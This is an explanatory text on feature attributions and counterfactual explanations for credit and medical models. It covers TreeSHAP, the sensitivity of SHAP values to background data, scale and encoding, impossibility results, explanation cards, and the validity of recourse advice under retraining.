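TreeSHAP improved on Saabas values, a faster method that credits features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. When an outcome requires several features together, Saabas values give most of the credit to features near the leaves and little to those near the root.

Papers often describe the original TreeSHAP as exact and conditional. It is exact, in that running it again gives the same values, but it is conditional only in a loose sense. Take the loan model's DM term and write it as a tree. The tree can ask about debt first or about the missed payment first, and its predictions are the same either way. In the correlated population, the term's 0.164 divides as follows:

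| Method | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.052 | 0.112 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.028 | 0.136 |
| Original TreeSHAP, debt at the top | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| Original TreeSHAP, missed payment at the top | 0.012 | 0.152 |

Debt's value is more than five times as large in one tree as in the other. With debt at the top, the branch shares below it reflect how common missed payments are among people with high debt, but the shares at the top don't depend on missed payments. The method therefore accounts for the correlation in only one direction. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Scott Lundberg, the lead developer of SHAP, what distribution TreeSHAP assumed, he answered that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

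A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, does not have this problem. It compares the applicant with one background case at a time. Wherever the two would take different branches, it follows both, and at each leaf it calculates each feature's credit. It then averages the results over the background cases. Its running time is proportional to the number of background cases, and *Explainable AI for Trees* used 200.

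The values are exact for those 200 cases, but a different 200 would give slightly different values. For example, if 23% of the sampled loan applicants had missed a payment instead of 20%, and nothing else differed, the missed payment's value in the independent population would be 0.154 instead of 0.16.

### Background data, scale and encoding

A deliberate change of background can do more than shift the values a little. It can change which feature comes first, as it does here for the applicant with all three problems:

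| Background data | Average prediction | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of applicant, equally common | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| The independent population above | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| One applicant with none of the problems | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

All three rows are correct, but each compares her with different people. A company could exploit this. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, Fool SHAP, which selects background cases to make a protected feature such as race look less important.

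SHAP values also depend on the scale of the model's output. Many classifiers add up log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the total into a probability. A rise in risk from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 1.21 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 adds only 0.41. On the log-odds scale, the same applicant's values in the independent population are 0.37 for income, 0.62 for debt and 0.80 for the missed payment. They add up to 1.79, which is a difference in log-odds rather than in probability. The starting point also shifts from a risk of 0.17 to 0.143, the risk that corresponds to the average log-odds.

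The choice of scale can also change the order of the features. For the applicant with low income and high debt but no missed payment, income and debt tie at 0.06 on the probability scale, but income leads 0.45 to 0.44 on the log-odds scale. If the bank could list only one reason for refusing her, the reason would depend on the scale. There is no simple way to convert values exactly between the scales, so a reviewer who needs the other scale should rerun the calculation.

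The way a feature is encoded as numbers can change SHAP values even when the model's predictions stay the same. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues gives an example with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. When the reference case is all zeros, being male gets a value of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model is rewritten to give the same predictions. Using the average person as the reference removes the discrepancy.

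Hwang and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. They grouped ages into 12 equal ranges, replaced each age with the median of its range, and recomputed the SHAP values for the same model. The SHAP value for age fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place. In other experiments its rank moved by as many as 20 places, but there they retrained the model on the grouped ages, so part of the shift came from the change in the model.

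They also showed how a company could do this deliberately, by searching for the age ranges that hide the feature best. As a limited safeguard, they measured how often the SHAP values still added up to the model's original decision. This happened in 88.6% of cases with two age ranges and 94.6% with seven. On a second dataset, merging White and Black people into one category made race look almost irrelevant, and the explanations still matched the decisions 98% of the time. Checking the totals would therefore catch some of this manipulation but miss most of it. In their scenario, the auditor receives only data that the company has already processed, but an auditor with the raw records and the processing code could recompute the values with the original ages and categories.

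Even when nobody is cheating, SHAP may divide the effect of a category such as smoking between separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker". Hwang and colleagues add the parts together to get the total.

### What a report must state

Because computing SHAP values involves so many settings, a chart that omits them cannot be reproduced or properly interpreted. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, though it is not an agreed standard. The right-hand column below applies the checklist to the loan applicant in the correlated population, whose interventional values are 0.06, 0.102 and 0.152.

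| Item to report | Loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Model, output and case | The five-term formula; probability of default; the applicant with L = D = M = 1 |
| Features and how they are grouped or displayed | Three yes/no features, with the cut-offs for "low" income and "high" debt; signed values |
| Background data | All applicants: 40% low income, 50% high debt, 20% missed payment, 18% both of the last two |
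| How missing features are filled in | Interventional |
| Which coalitions are used | All eight |
| Which axioms hold | All four; a feature the model ignores gets zero |
| Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | None needed; exact calculation |
| Sanity check | Whether the values change when random numbers replace the model's coefficients |
| Test of faithfulness or stability | Drop in risk from changing one input alone: income 0.10, debt 0.30, missed payment 0.25 |
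| Known weaknesses in this setting | Debt and missed payments are correlated, so some of the cases used are rare in reality |

Sarpong and Commey also fill in the checklist for a credit-risk model made of boosted trees, with 14 features and 1,000 background cases. They report that the output is a probability and that the calculation is exact, with no sampling error. But if the trees add up log-odds, as they usually do in boosted classifiers, interventional TreeSHAP can only approximate the values on the probability scale. And unless the 1,000 cases are the whole training set, another 1,000 would give somewhat different values. For someone else to reproduce the values, the report would have to identify the exact background cases, the model and software versions, and the scale on which the trees add up.

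## What can be concluded from a SHAP value

A SHAP value compares one person with the background data, but people often read more into it. Even when the software calculates the values exactly, a positive value does not necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the score, a value of zero does not necessarily mean that the feature does not matter, and similar people may not have similar values.

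### A model with one feature

If a model predicts x² from a single feature, x, and x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in the background data, the average prediction is 1/3. Because x is the only feature, its SHAP value must account for the whole difference between the prediction and the average, so it equals x² − 1/3.

| x | Prediction | SHAP value | Slope of the model at x |
|---|---|---|---|
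| −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 | −1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.8 |

At x = 0.577 the SHAP value is about zero because the prediction there is average, but the slope is 1.15, so the feature matters. At x = 0.3 the SHAP value is negative, although raising x would raise the prediction. The SHAP values at x = −0.9 and x = 0.9 are identical, but raising x lowers the prediction at −0.9 and raises it at 0.9.

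Signs are more reliable in the loan model, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the risk. Interventional SHAP gives a positive value to every problem the applicant has and a negative value to every problem she doesn't have. The sizes of the values can still be misleading. For the applicant with all three problems, high debt has a value of 0.11 in the independent population, but her risk would fall by 0.30 if her debt were low.

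### Why no rule for reading the values always works

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, under fairly mild conditions, no rule for interpreting SHAP values, such as trusting only large ones, works for every model.

The theorem concerns a reviewer who sees only the attributions and wants to know how a model behaves when one feature moves within a small interval around its current value. The reviewer might want to know, for example, whether the score rises or falls. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties.

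The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the background data lie outside the small interval.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

The proof works by changing the model far from the case being explained. For example, the model could keep the x² curve up to x = 0.5 and continue from there as a straight line. Changing the line's slope changes the average prediction, and therefore the SHAP value at x = 0.3, but not how the model behaves near 0.3.

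| Slope of the line beyond x = 0.5 | Average prediction | SHAP value at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.44 | 0.59 | −0.50 |
| −2.56 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| −5.76 | −0.11 | 0.20 |

With the right slope, the SHAP value can be any number, whether the model rises or falls around x = 0.3. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same SHAP value, and no rule based on that value can distinguish them.

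Bilodeau and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing. Tossing a coin gives the right answer for half of the rising models and half of the falling ones, on average, while always answering "rising" is right for all the rising models and none of the falling ones. In both cases the two success rates add up to 100%, and by the theorem, no rule can guarantee a higher total. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time about every rising model, it is right at most 20% of the time about some falling models.

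This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that SHAP misleads half the time on a real bank's model. It also does not apply to linear models. If a reviewer knows that a model is linear, she can find a feature's slope by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. The theorem does not cover the small loan model either, because that model's features are all 0 or 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the theorem for interventional SHAP. They expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved it.

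The sign of a SHAP value can mislead even in very simple models. In a test on curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of the SHAP value at x = 1 disagreed with the direction of the slope for more than a quarter of the curves, for certain background data.

### Tests on trained networks

Real models might not behave as badly as the theorem allows. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three standard image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, with different random seeds, and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network.

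They then tried to use the attributions to answer two questions. The first was whether raising a feature would raise the output, which matters for recourse. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, which matters for finding features the model should ignore. To get the true answers, they made 20 copies of each case, shifted the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

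SHAP did little better than random guessing on almost every dataset, for both questions and across 40 cut-offs. Shifts of 1% to 50% gave similar results. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the model at the case itself, did much better, so the questions were answerable at least for those datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing.

These results are evidence against using a SHAP value to infer whether a prediction would rise or fall if the feature changed. They do not show a fault in the calculation, because SHAP values are not defined to give that direction. All the models were neural networks, so the experiments do not show how often the same inference fails for boosted trees.

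### A zero for the feature that decides

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for treating values near zero as proof of no effect. The study reported that eligibility criteria with such values "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival", a measure of how well patients survived. Each criterion was a yes/no feature, because researchers could only keep or remove it. The theorem does not directly cover such features, but a zero can be misleading for them too.

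In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) imagine a college that uses a model to predict how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for honours students. For other students, it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban household, 4 if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, and 0 if they study sciences or humanities.

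If all twelve kinds of student are equally common, the model's average prediction is 1.42. Its prediction for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences is 1. Her SHAP values are 0 for being an honours student, 0.08 for her urban household and −0.50 for studying sciences. But changing her household or subject would not change her prediction, while losing her honours status would reduce it to 0.

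The zero comes from effects that cancel out:

| Already known about her | Average prediction | After learning that she is an honours student | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| urban household | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| sciences | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/6 |
| both | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/3 |

The result also depends on the model's predictions for students quite unlike her. If the model predicted 3 and 2 for the arts students instead of 7 and 4, her honours status would have the largest SHAP value, 0.28, even though the predictions for every honours student would be unchanged.

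Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such problems are among all yes/no classifiers with four yes/no features. None was as misleading as the college model, which gives zero to every feature that matters and a non-zero value to every feature that doesn't, but more than 99% had at least one milder problem from their list. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues give an example of a continuous model whose deciding feature also gets zero, so the problem is not limited to models that jump between a few values.

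SHAP's defenders could reply that the values are correct answers to a different question. Science students in this college do take up fewer activities than average, so learning the student's subject should lower our guess of how many she takes up. But it would be a mistake to tell her that her honours status played no part in the prediction.

### Corrected scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula but give a coalition of features the value 1 if those features guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature then gets a score of zero only if it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. In the college example, honours status gets 1 and the other two features get 0.

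For the loan applicant with low income, high debt and a missed payment, high debt combined with either of the other two problems guarantees a refusal. Low income and a missed payment together do not, because the bank would lend if her debt were low. The corrected scores are 2/3 for debt and 1/6 for each of the others. In the independent population, ordinary SHAP instead ranks the missed payment first.

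The corrected scores have drawbacks. They ignore how far her risk is above the threshold, so a risk of 0.23 counts the same as one of 0.50. They are also harder to compute. For some types of classifier, ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

An option that takes less computation is to run the usual SHAP software on a function that outputs 1 when the decision matches the applicant's and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. However, the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, and the modified version is not guaranteed to work in general.

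For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues estimated the corrected scores by sampling. They compared the resulting rankings of the top five features with SHAP's and found "essentially no correlation". That description seems too strong, because the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for classifying handwritten digits to 0.84 for classifying iris flowers.

### What one person's values show about other people

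Similar people can have very different SHAP values. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues trained a random forest with no limit on tree depth to predict heart disease, then compared one patient with the 50 most similar patients. Some patients of nearly the same age had positive SHAP values for age, and others had negative ones. In a model of 100 boosted trees, each only three levels deep, most patients around age 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1.

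Suppose a bank tells an applicant her score. Many models could have produced that score, and they may treat other people very differently. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat others. More precisely, for a large enough random sample of people, the explanation must have some chance of ruling out a combination of predictions that the score alone allowed.

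Interventional SHAP provably fails to meet even this low standard for decision trees of unlimited depth with continuous features. SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other people in a small region of the feature space that contains none of those cases. The tree could then predict anything for these people without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

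If the tree has at most K levels, it has at most 2^K leaves and can sort people into only that many groups. SHAP therefore becomes informative once the sample is large enough. The proof relies on samples of about 2^K people, or roughly a thousand for ten levels and a billion for thirty, so the guarantee has little practical value for a large model.

Knowing how much SHAP values vary between similar applicants can help more. Suppose the bank shows that, for every applicant within certain ranges of income and age, each of the model's three SHAP values is within 0.05 of hers. Since the values add up to the score minus a fixed average, these applicants' scores must all be within 0.15 of hers. If her score is 0.50, theirs are between 0.35 and 0.65, and the bank would refuse them all.

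### Additive models

SHAP works best on additive models, which add up separate functions of single features. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value is the value of its function minus that function's average. We can infer little about the slope from a single SHAP value, even in the x² model, which is additive. But the difference between two of a feature's SHAP values exactly equals the change in the prediction when only that feature changes. For example, between x = 0.3 and x = 0.5, the SHAP value and the prediction both rise by 0.16.

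Even this does not show what happens between or beyond those two points. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP remains uninformative for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, because each function can jump between any two values.

When features interact, even the differences can be wrong. The table shows the loan applicant's SHAP values with high and low debt in the independent population.

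| Her debt | Income's value | Debt's value | Missed payment's value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| low | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Her predicted risk falls by 0.30, but the SHAP value for debt falls by only 0.22. The other 0.08 comes from the SHAP value for the missed payment, which adds less to the prediction when debt is low. A SHAP dependence plot for debt would not show that 0.08, because it charts only debt's SHAP values across many people.

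Interactions between features can make a feature's effect appear to run in the opposite direction. In a plot by Günther and colleagues, the SHAP value for age seems to rise with age, but when they raised one patient's age and held everything else constant, the predicted score fell.

### Changing the feature and running the model again

The simplest way to find out what a change would do is to change the input and rerun the model. For the applicant with all three problems, changing debt alone lowers the risk most, although SHAP ranks the missed payment higher. The drops for income, debt and the missed payment (0.10, 0.30 and 0.25) add up to 0.65, which is more than her whole risk, because the drops for debt and the missed payment both include the 0.20 interaction between them. Rerunning the model shows the effect of each change but does not divide the score among the inputs, so SHAP is still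 useful for explaining why she scores above average.

A yes/no feature needs only one extra run. For a continuous feature, the reviewer has to try several values and could miss a narrow spike between them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough if the model's steepness has a known limit. In their example, the output cannot change by more than the input does, and the reviewer wants to know whether a 5% change in the input could move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, testing five randomly chosen values of a single feature would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 runs, because the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

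This remedy requires access to the model, which an applicant or a doctor rarely has. It also shows only how the model responds. In real life, a person's debt may not change unless other features change too.

### The SHAP explanation card

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should run these extra checks and report the results on an explanation card. The card accompanies the usual output and states in plain language which conclusions hold for this case. They designed one card for counterfactual explanations and another for SHAP. The SHAP card is meant for a doctor using a heart-disease model.

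The software builds the SHAP card as follows:

1. It finds the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and records the range of each feature among them, such as ages 29 to 62. These ranges define the region that the card covers.
2. For each feature, it plots these patients' SHAP values and fits a line through them.
3. It varies the feature for each patient within the range, holding the patient's other features constant, and records how the prediction changes. This gives one curve per patient, which it shifts to pass through that patient's SHAP value.
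4. It draws dotted lines along the highest and lowest points of all these curves. The space between them is the error envelope.

If the envelope is narrow, the doctor can read the plot as roughly showing how the prediction changes with the feature. The card includes a warning against this reading when the envelope is wide.

In the loan model, if the region includes all eight kinds of applicant and the SHAP values are computed from the independent population, the envelope for debt runs from −0.19 to −0.04 at low debt and from 0.04 to 0.19 at high debt. Going from low to high debt must then raise the risk by between 0.08 and 0.38. The true increase is 0.10 for applicants without a missed payment and 0.30 for those with one. The card would correctly show that higher debt raises everyone's risk, but would leave the size of the increase quite uncertain.

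On a real model, the envelope covers only the patients used to draw it, so another patient in the same region could fall outside it. It also reflects changes to one feature at a time, so it does not show what happens when two change together. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards help doctors avoid mistakes. They also acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the counterfactual card.

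## Finding counterfactual explanations and testing whether they hold

Changing an input and rerunning the model tests a change that the reviewer already has in mind. A counterfactual search goes through the possible changes to find one that reverses the decision, preferably a small one. For the loan applicant with low income, high debt and a missed payment, anyone can do the search by hand. Her risk is 0.50, the bank lends below 0.22, and her record can change in seven ways:

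| Change to her record | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.40 | refuse |
| Missed payment no longer recent | 0.25 | refuse |
| Low debt | 0.20 | lend |
| Higher income and no missed payment | 0.15 | lend |
| Low debt and no missed payment | 0.15 | lend |
| Higher income and low debt | 0.10 | lend |
| All three | 0.05 | lend |

Moving to low debt is the only single change that gets her the loan, but the missed payment has the largest SHAP value in the independent population. If she read the SHAP values as advice, she would wait until the missed payment was no longer recent and reapply. The bank would refuse her again, because her risk must fall by more than 0.28 and removing the missed payment lowers it by only 0.25.

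She could also get the loan with a higher income and no missed payment, although neither would be enough alone. The other successful rows all combine low debt with at least one unnecessary change.

### The objective

Real models allow far too many changes to list. Wachter and colleagues therefore treat the search as an optimisation problem, in which software looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

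λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's current record.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, and y′ is the output she wants. The squared gap penalises records that miss the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two records, which penalises large changes.
- λ is the weight on hitting the target. The software solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

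For the loan applicant, the target y′ is 0.20 and each changed feature counts as a distance of 1. Leaving her record unchanged misses the target by 0.30 and scores 0.09λ. Lowering her debt hits the target exactly and scores 1. This is the lowest score only when λ is above about 11. Below that, the lowest score comes from changing nothing, which doesn't give a useful counterfactual.

The choice of target also affects the counterfactual. With a target of 0.05, the lowest risk in the model, the squared gap still penalises her at a risk of 0.20, even though the bank would already lend. Once λ passes 400, the counterfactual changes all three features.

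Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely it varies, and adding up the results. A large change adds little to the distance if people differ a lot on that feature. Using absolute rather than squared changes also favours counterfactuals that alter only a few features. But the formula fails for many yes/no features. For example, 80% of loan applicants have no missed payment, so the MAD of that feature is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero.

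Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the choice of distance matters. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the researchers looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared changes, the counterfactuals included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead, with one strong student's score falling from 48 to 32.4.

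### Several answers, and answers a person can use

A single counterfactual may require a change the applicant cannot make. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that searches for several counterfactuals at once. Its objective penalizes counterfactuals that do not reverse the decision, penalizes distance from the original record, and rewards differences among the counterfactuals.

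For two answers at distance d from each other, the diversity reward is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical. If each differing feature again counts as 1, offering the loan applicant "low debt" and "low debt and no missed payment" gives a reward of 0.75. Offering her "low debt" and "higher income and no missed payment" gives her a real choice, since the two differ in all three features, and the reward rises to 0.94.

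DiCE also replaces the squared gap with a penalty that drops to zero once the output passes the threshold by a set margin, so it does not favor larger changes than people need to make. Users can limit a feature's range or specify which features may change.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, builds limits on feature changes into the search for counterfactuals. As Vidal and Ferry describe the method, it allows for features that cannot change, features that can change in only one direction, and a separate penalty for changing each feature. Age, for example, can only go up. Limits on single features still leave some impossible combinations. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advice to get a higher degree and become younger, and propose filtering out counterfactuals that break known causal rules.

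A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that the altered record should resemble those of real people. This requirement can conflict with keeping changes small. In the correlated population described earlier, only 2% of applicants have both low debt and a recent missed payment, and fewer than 1% also have a low income. Lowering the applicant's debt would put her in that last group, where a real model would have had little data to learn from. A strict plausibility rule could therefore exclude the only single change that works. A counterfactual with higher income and no missed payment would put her among the 19% of applicants whose only problem is high debt, but it requires two changes.

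### Exact search and why it is hard

DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues both use gradient descent, which starts from a random record and improves it in small steps. According to Vidal and Ferry, such methods can get stuck, return far larger changes than necessary, or fail to find a counterfactual when one exists.

Exact methods avoid these problems by expressing the whole model as constraints for a solver. For an ensemble of decision trees, the constraints describe the altered record's path through every tree. The solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, and users can add rules about plausibility or fixed features as extra constraints. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one common type of problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware.

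*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews how hard it is to find counterfactual explanations for different models. Fast methods exist for linear classifiers and single decision trees. Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard for ensembles of trees and for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem hard even for a linear classifier, if a neural network is used to assess plausibility.

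Approximating the best counterfactual is also hard. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a score on Wachter and colleagues' objective within any fixed multiple of the best possible score. The result holds even if the multiple grows exponentially with model size, and it covers tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour models and ReLU networks with just one hidden layer.

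These proofs cover worst cases with yes/no inputs. They do not show that a bank's model will be hard to search, and Artelt and colleagues note that imperfect methods often produce useful explanations. But the proofs do affect what evidence a reviewer should accept. She can check that a counterfactual works by running the model once. She needs an exact search to check a claim that it is the smallest change, or that no change would have helped, because a gradient method may have missed a better answer.

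### Why a changed input is not an action

A counterfactual can lower an applicant's debt by changing one number, but paying off the debt may take years and affect other parts of her life. Wachter and colleagues leave out such effects and treat features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that an applicant does not need one to check her records for mistakes. If the bank has recorded her debt wrongly, correcting the record will not change her income.

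The assumption is less suitable for advice. For the applicant with all three problems, raising her income alone gives a risk of 0.40, so a counterfactual search rejects that change. But if she finds a better-paid job and uses the extra money to pay off her debt, her risk falls to 0.10 and the bank lends. The search would list this as two changes and might penalize both, although the second follows from the first.

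Side effects can also raise an applicant's risk. Another applicant, with low income, high debt and no missed payment, has a risk of 0.25. A higher income would reduce it to 0.15. But if she changes jobs to earn more and misses a payment while waiting for her first salary, her risk will rise to 0.40.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares counterfactual explanations with two methods that allow for such effects. Karimi and colleagues developed the first, which is called causal recourse, and König and colleagues developed the second.

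| Method | Finds the cheapest | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | altered record | The model accepts it |
| Causal recourse | action | The model probably accepts the person after the action has affected her other features |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | action | The person probably becomes qualified, for example able to repay |

Both causal methods require knowing which features affect which others, and their more individualized versions require a full causal model. Reviewers rarely have one, but they can still ask whether each recommended change is something a person does or only an entry in her record, and what else would probably change along with it.

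### Overshooting and changes in other features

Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income and save $5,000 a year for two years. The bank has confirmed only that a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and exactly $14,000 would get the loan. By the time she has saved the money, she will be 34 and earning more, and she may have saved more than she needed to.

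An applicant who plans to follow a counterfactual relies on two assumptions that a reviewer can test. The first is that going beyond the target does no harm, which the reviewer can check by continuing to increase the recommended feature and rerunning the model. The second is that the advice still works if other features change, which the reviewer can check by varying them around the counterfactual. The reviewer can also apply the same change to similar applicants to see whether it works for them.

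Günther and colleagues' explanation card for counterfactuals reports the results of these tests. In their main example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant without savings is advised to open a savings account and save 100 DM. The card says she can save more, and that her housing and other loans make no difference. However, the advice holds only if she does not open a checking account, which she could easily do while arranging her savings if she had not seen the card. A change in her job or number of dependants might also invalidate the advice. The card also says that the bank refuses similar applicants under the age of 26.5 for the same reason and gives them the same advice.

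A second card shows that advice can also fail when someone exceeds it. A model predicts a low income for a woman with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. It stays valid if she works longer, but not if her education goes beyond a master's.

In the loan model, both kinds of card are easy to write. For the applicant with all three problems, the card could state that low debt gets her the loan whatever happens to her income or payments. This is true of everyone the bank refuses. For the applicant whose risk is 0.25, either higher income or low debt alone would reduce her risk to 0.15. If she then missed a payment, her risk would be 0.40 with the higher income and 0.20 with the low debt, so only the low debt would still get her the loan.

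*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) formally defines two kinds of validity. A counterfactual explanation is weakly valid if its new feature values reverse the decision when everything else about the person stays the same. It is strongly valid if nobody with those values gets the original decision, whatever their other features are. Nearly all existing methods guarantee only weak validity.

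Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can always find a strongly valid answer that consists only of changes to the person's record. For instance, a model might approve people who have exactly one of two features. Someone with neither could be approved by gaining the first, but only while she lacked the second. A provider can at best state this condition, as a card does.

If a counterfactual is not stable when other features change, and not stable for similar applicants either, it is uninformative in the sense defined earlier for SHAP. Günther and colleagues prove this for models that can be any continuous function. Knowing that overshooting is safe does not by itself make the counterfactual informative. Even a tiny region of stability makes it informative in theory, but the region may be too small to matter to an applicant, so the card gives its limits.

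### Retraining

Advice that passes these tests may still fail if the bank updates its model before the applicant returns. König and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining invalidated earlier advice, sometimes even when the developers reused the same data.

Small counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to changes in the model. With a continuous feature such as income, the smallest change that works takes the applicant only just past the threshold. The loan applicant who lowers her debt has a risk of 0.20, 0.02 below the threshold. If defaults become more common and the bank raises the model's starting value from 0.05 to 0.08, her risk will rise to 0.23 and the bank will refuse her. Recalibrating the model can have the same effect.

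A reviewer can test for this by retraining the model with different random seeds or on data from another year, and counting how often the old advice still works. The bank can also build in a margin by searching for changes that bring the risk below, say, 0.18. The applicant would then have to change two things instead of only lowering her debt. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how often the model changes, so the bank should tell her about both options.

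### Advice that fails because people follow it

Retraining can also make advice stop working because people followed it. König and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a model to screen software engineers. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The degree teaches people about software, so it will probably remain a good sign even if many rejected candidates get one. GitHub activity is mostly a result of being a good programmer, and candidates can fake it with free tools. If many do, the company's next model will stop relying on GitHub activity and reject the people who followed the advice to increase it.

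The same could happen in the loan example. Suppose the 100 applicants with all three problems clear their recorded debts by borrowing from relatives, which does not appear in the bank's data. Their records now match those of 100 other applicants who have low income, low debt and a missed payment, and whose true risk is 0.20. The old model accepts all 200. If the first group's true risk is still 0.50, about 70 of the 200 will default, and a retrained model will give all of them a risk of 0.35. The bank will then refuse everyone with this record, including people it would have accepted before it gave anyone advice. The advice will still work after retraining only if the first group's true risk falls below 0.24.

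König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, advice can undermine itself in only two ways. It can recommend changing an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or it can recommend changing a cause, such as a degree, when the model has used an effect to choose who receives the advice.

They illustrate this second problem with a made-up population in which half the people have a degree. Of those with a degree, 55% are qualified, so a model with a threshold of 50% accepts them. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be weaker candidates. If these people all get degrees, only 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to 43%, and a retrained model rejects every degree holder.

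König and colleagues compared the three methods in the table above using five types of simulated data and one model of college admissions. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse dropped by nearly 80% after retraining. For people who had followed improvement-focused recourse, the rate did not change in any setting.

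These results show what can go wrong, but not how often. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change, so the first two methods always chose it. The admissions data were real, but the simulation relied on an assumed causal model. The experiments still support recommending only changes that make people better qualified, though a reviewer cannot tell from the model alone which changes do so. The loan model's prediction of 0.20 is based on people who already had low debt, and may not apply to someone who has just paid hers off.

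### Why similar people may need different advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no method that gives each person a single explanation can always be both robust and useful for recourse. An explanation is robust if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the explanation. It is useful for recourse if it points in a direction that would improve the person's result enough, whenever such a direction is within reach. For these models, a method that always provides recourse must sometimes give quite different advice to nearly identical applicants, who might reasonably expect similar advice.

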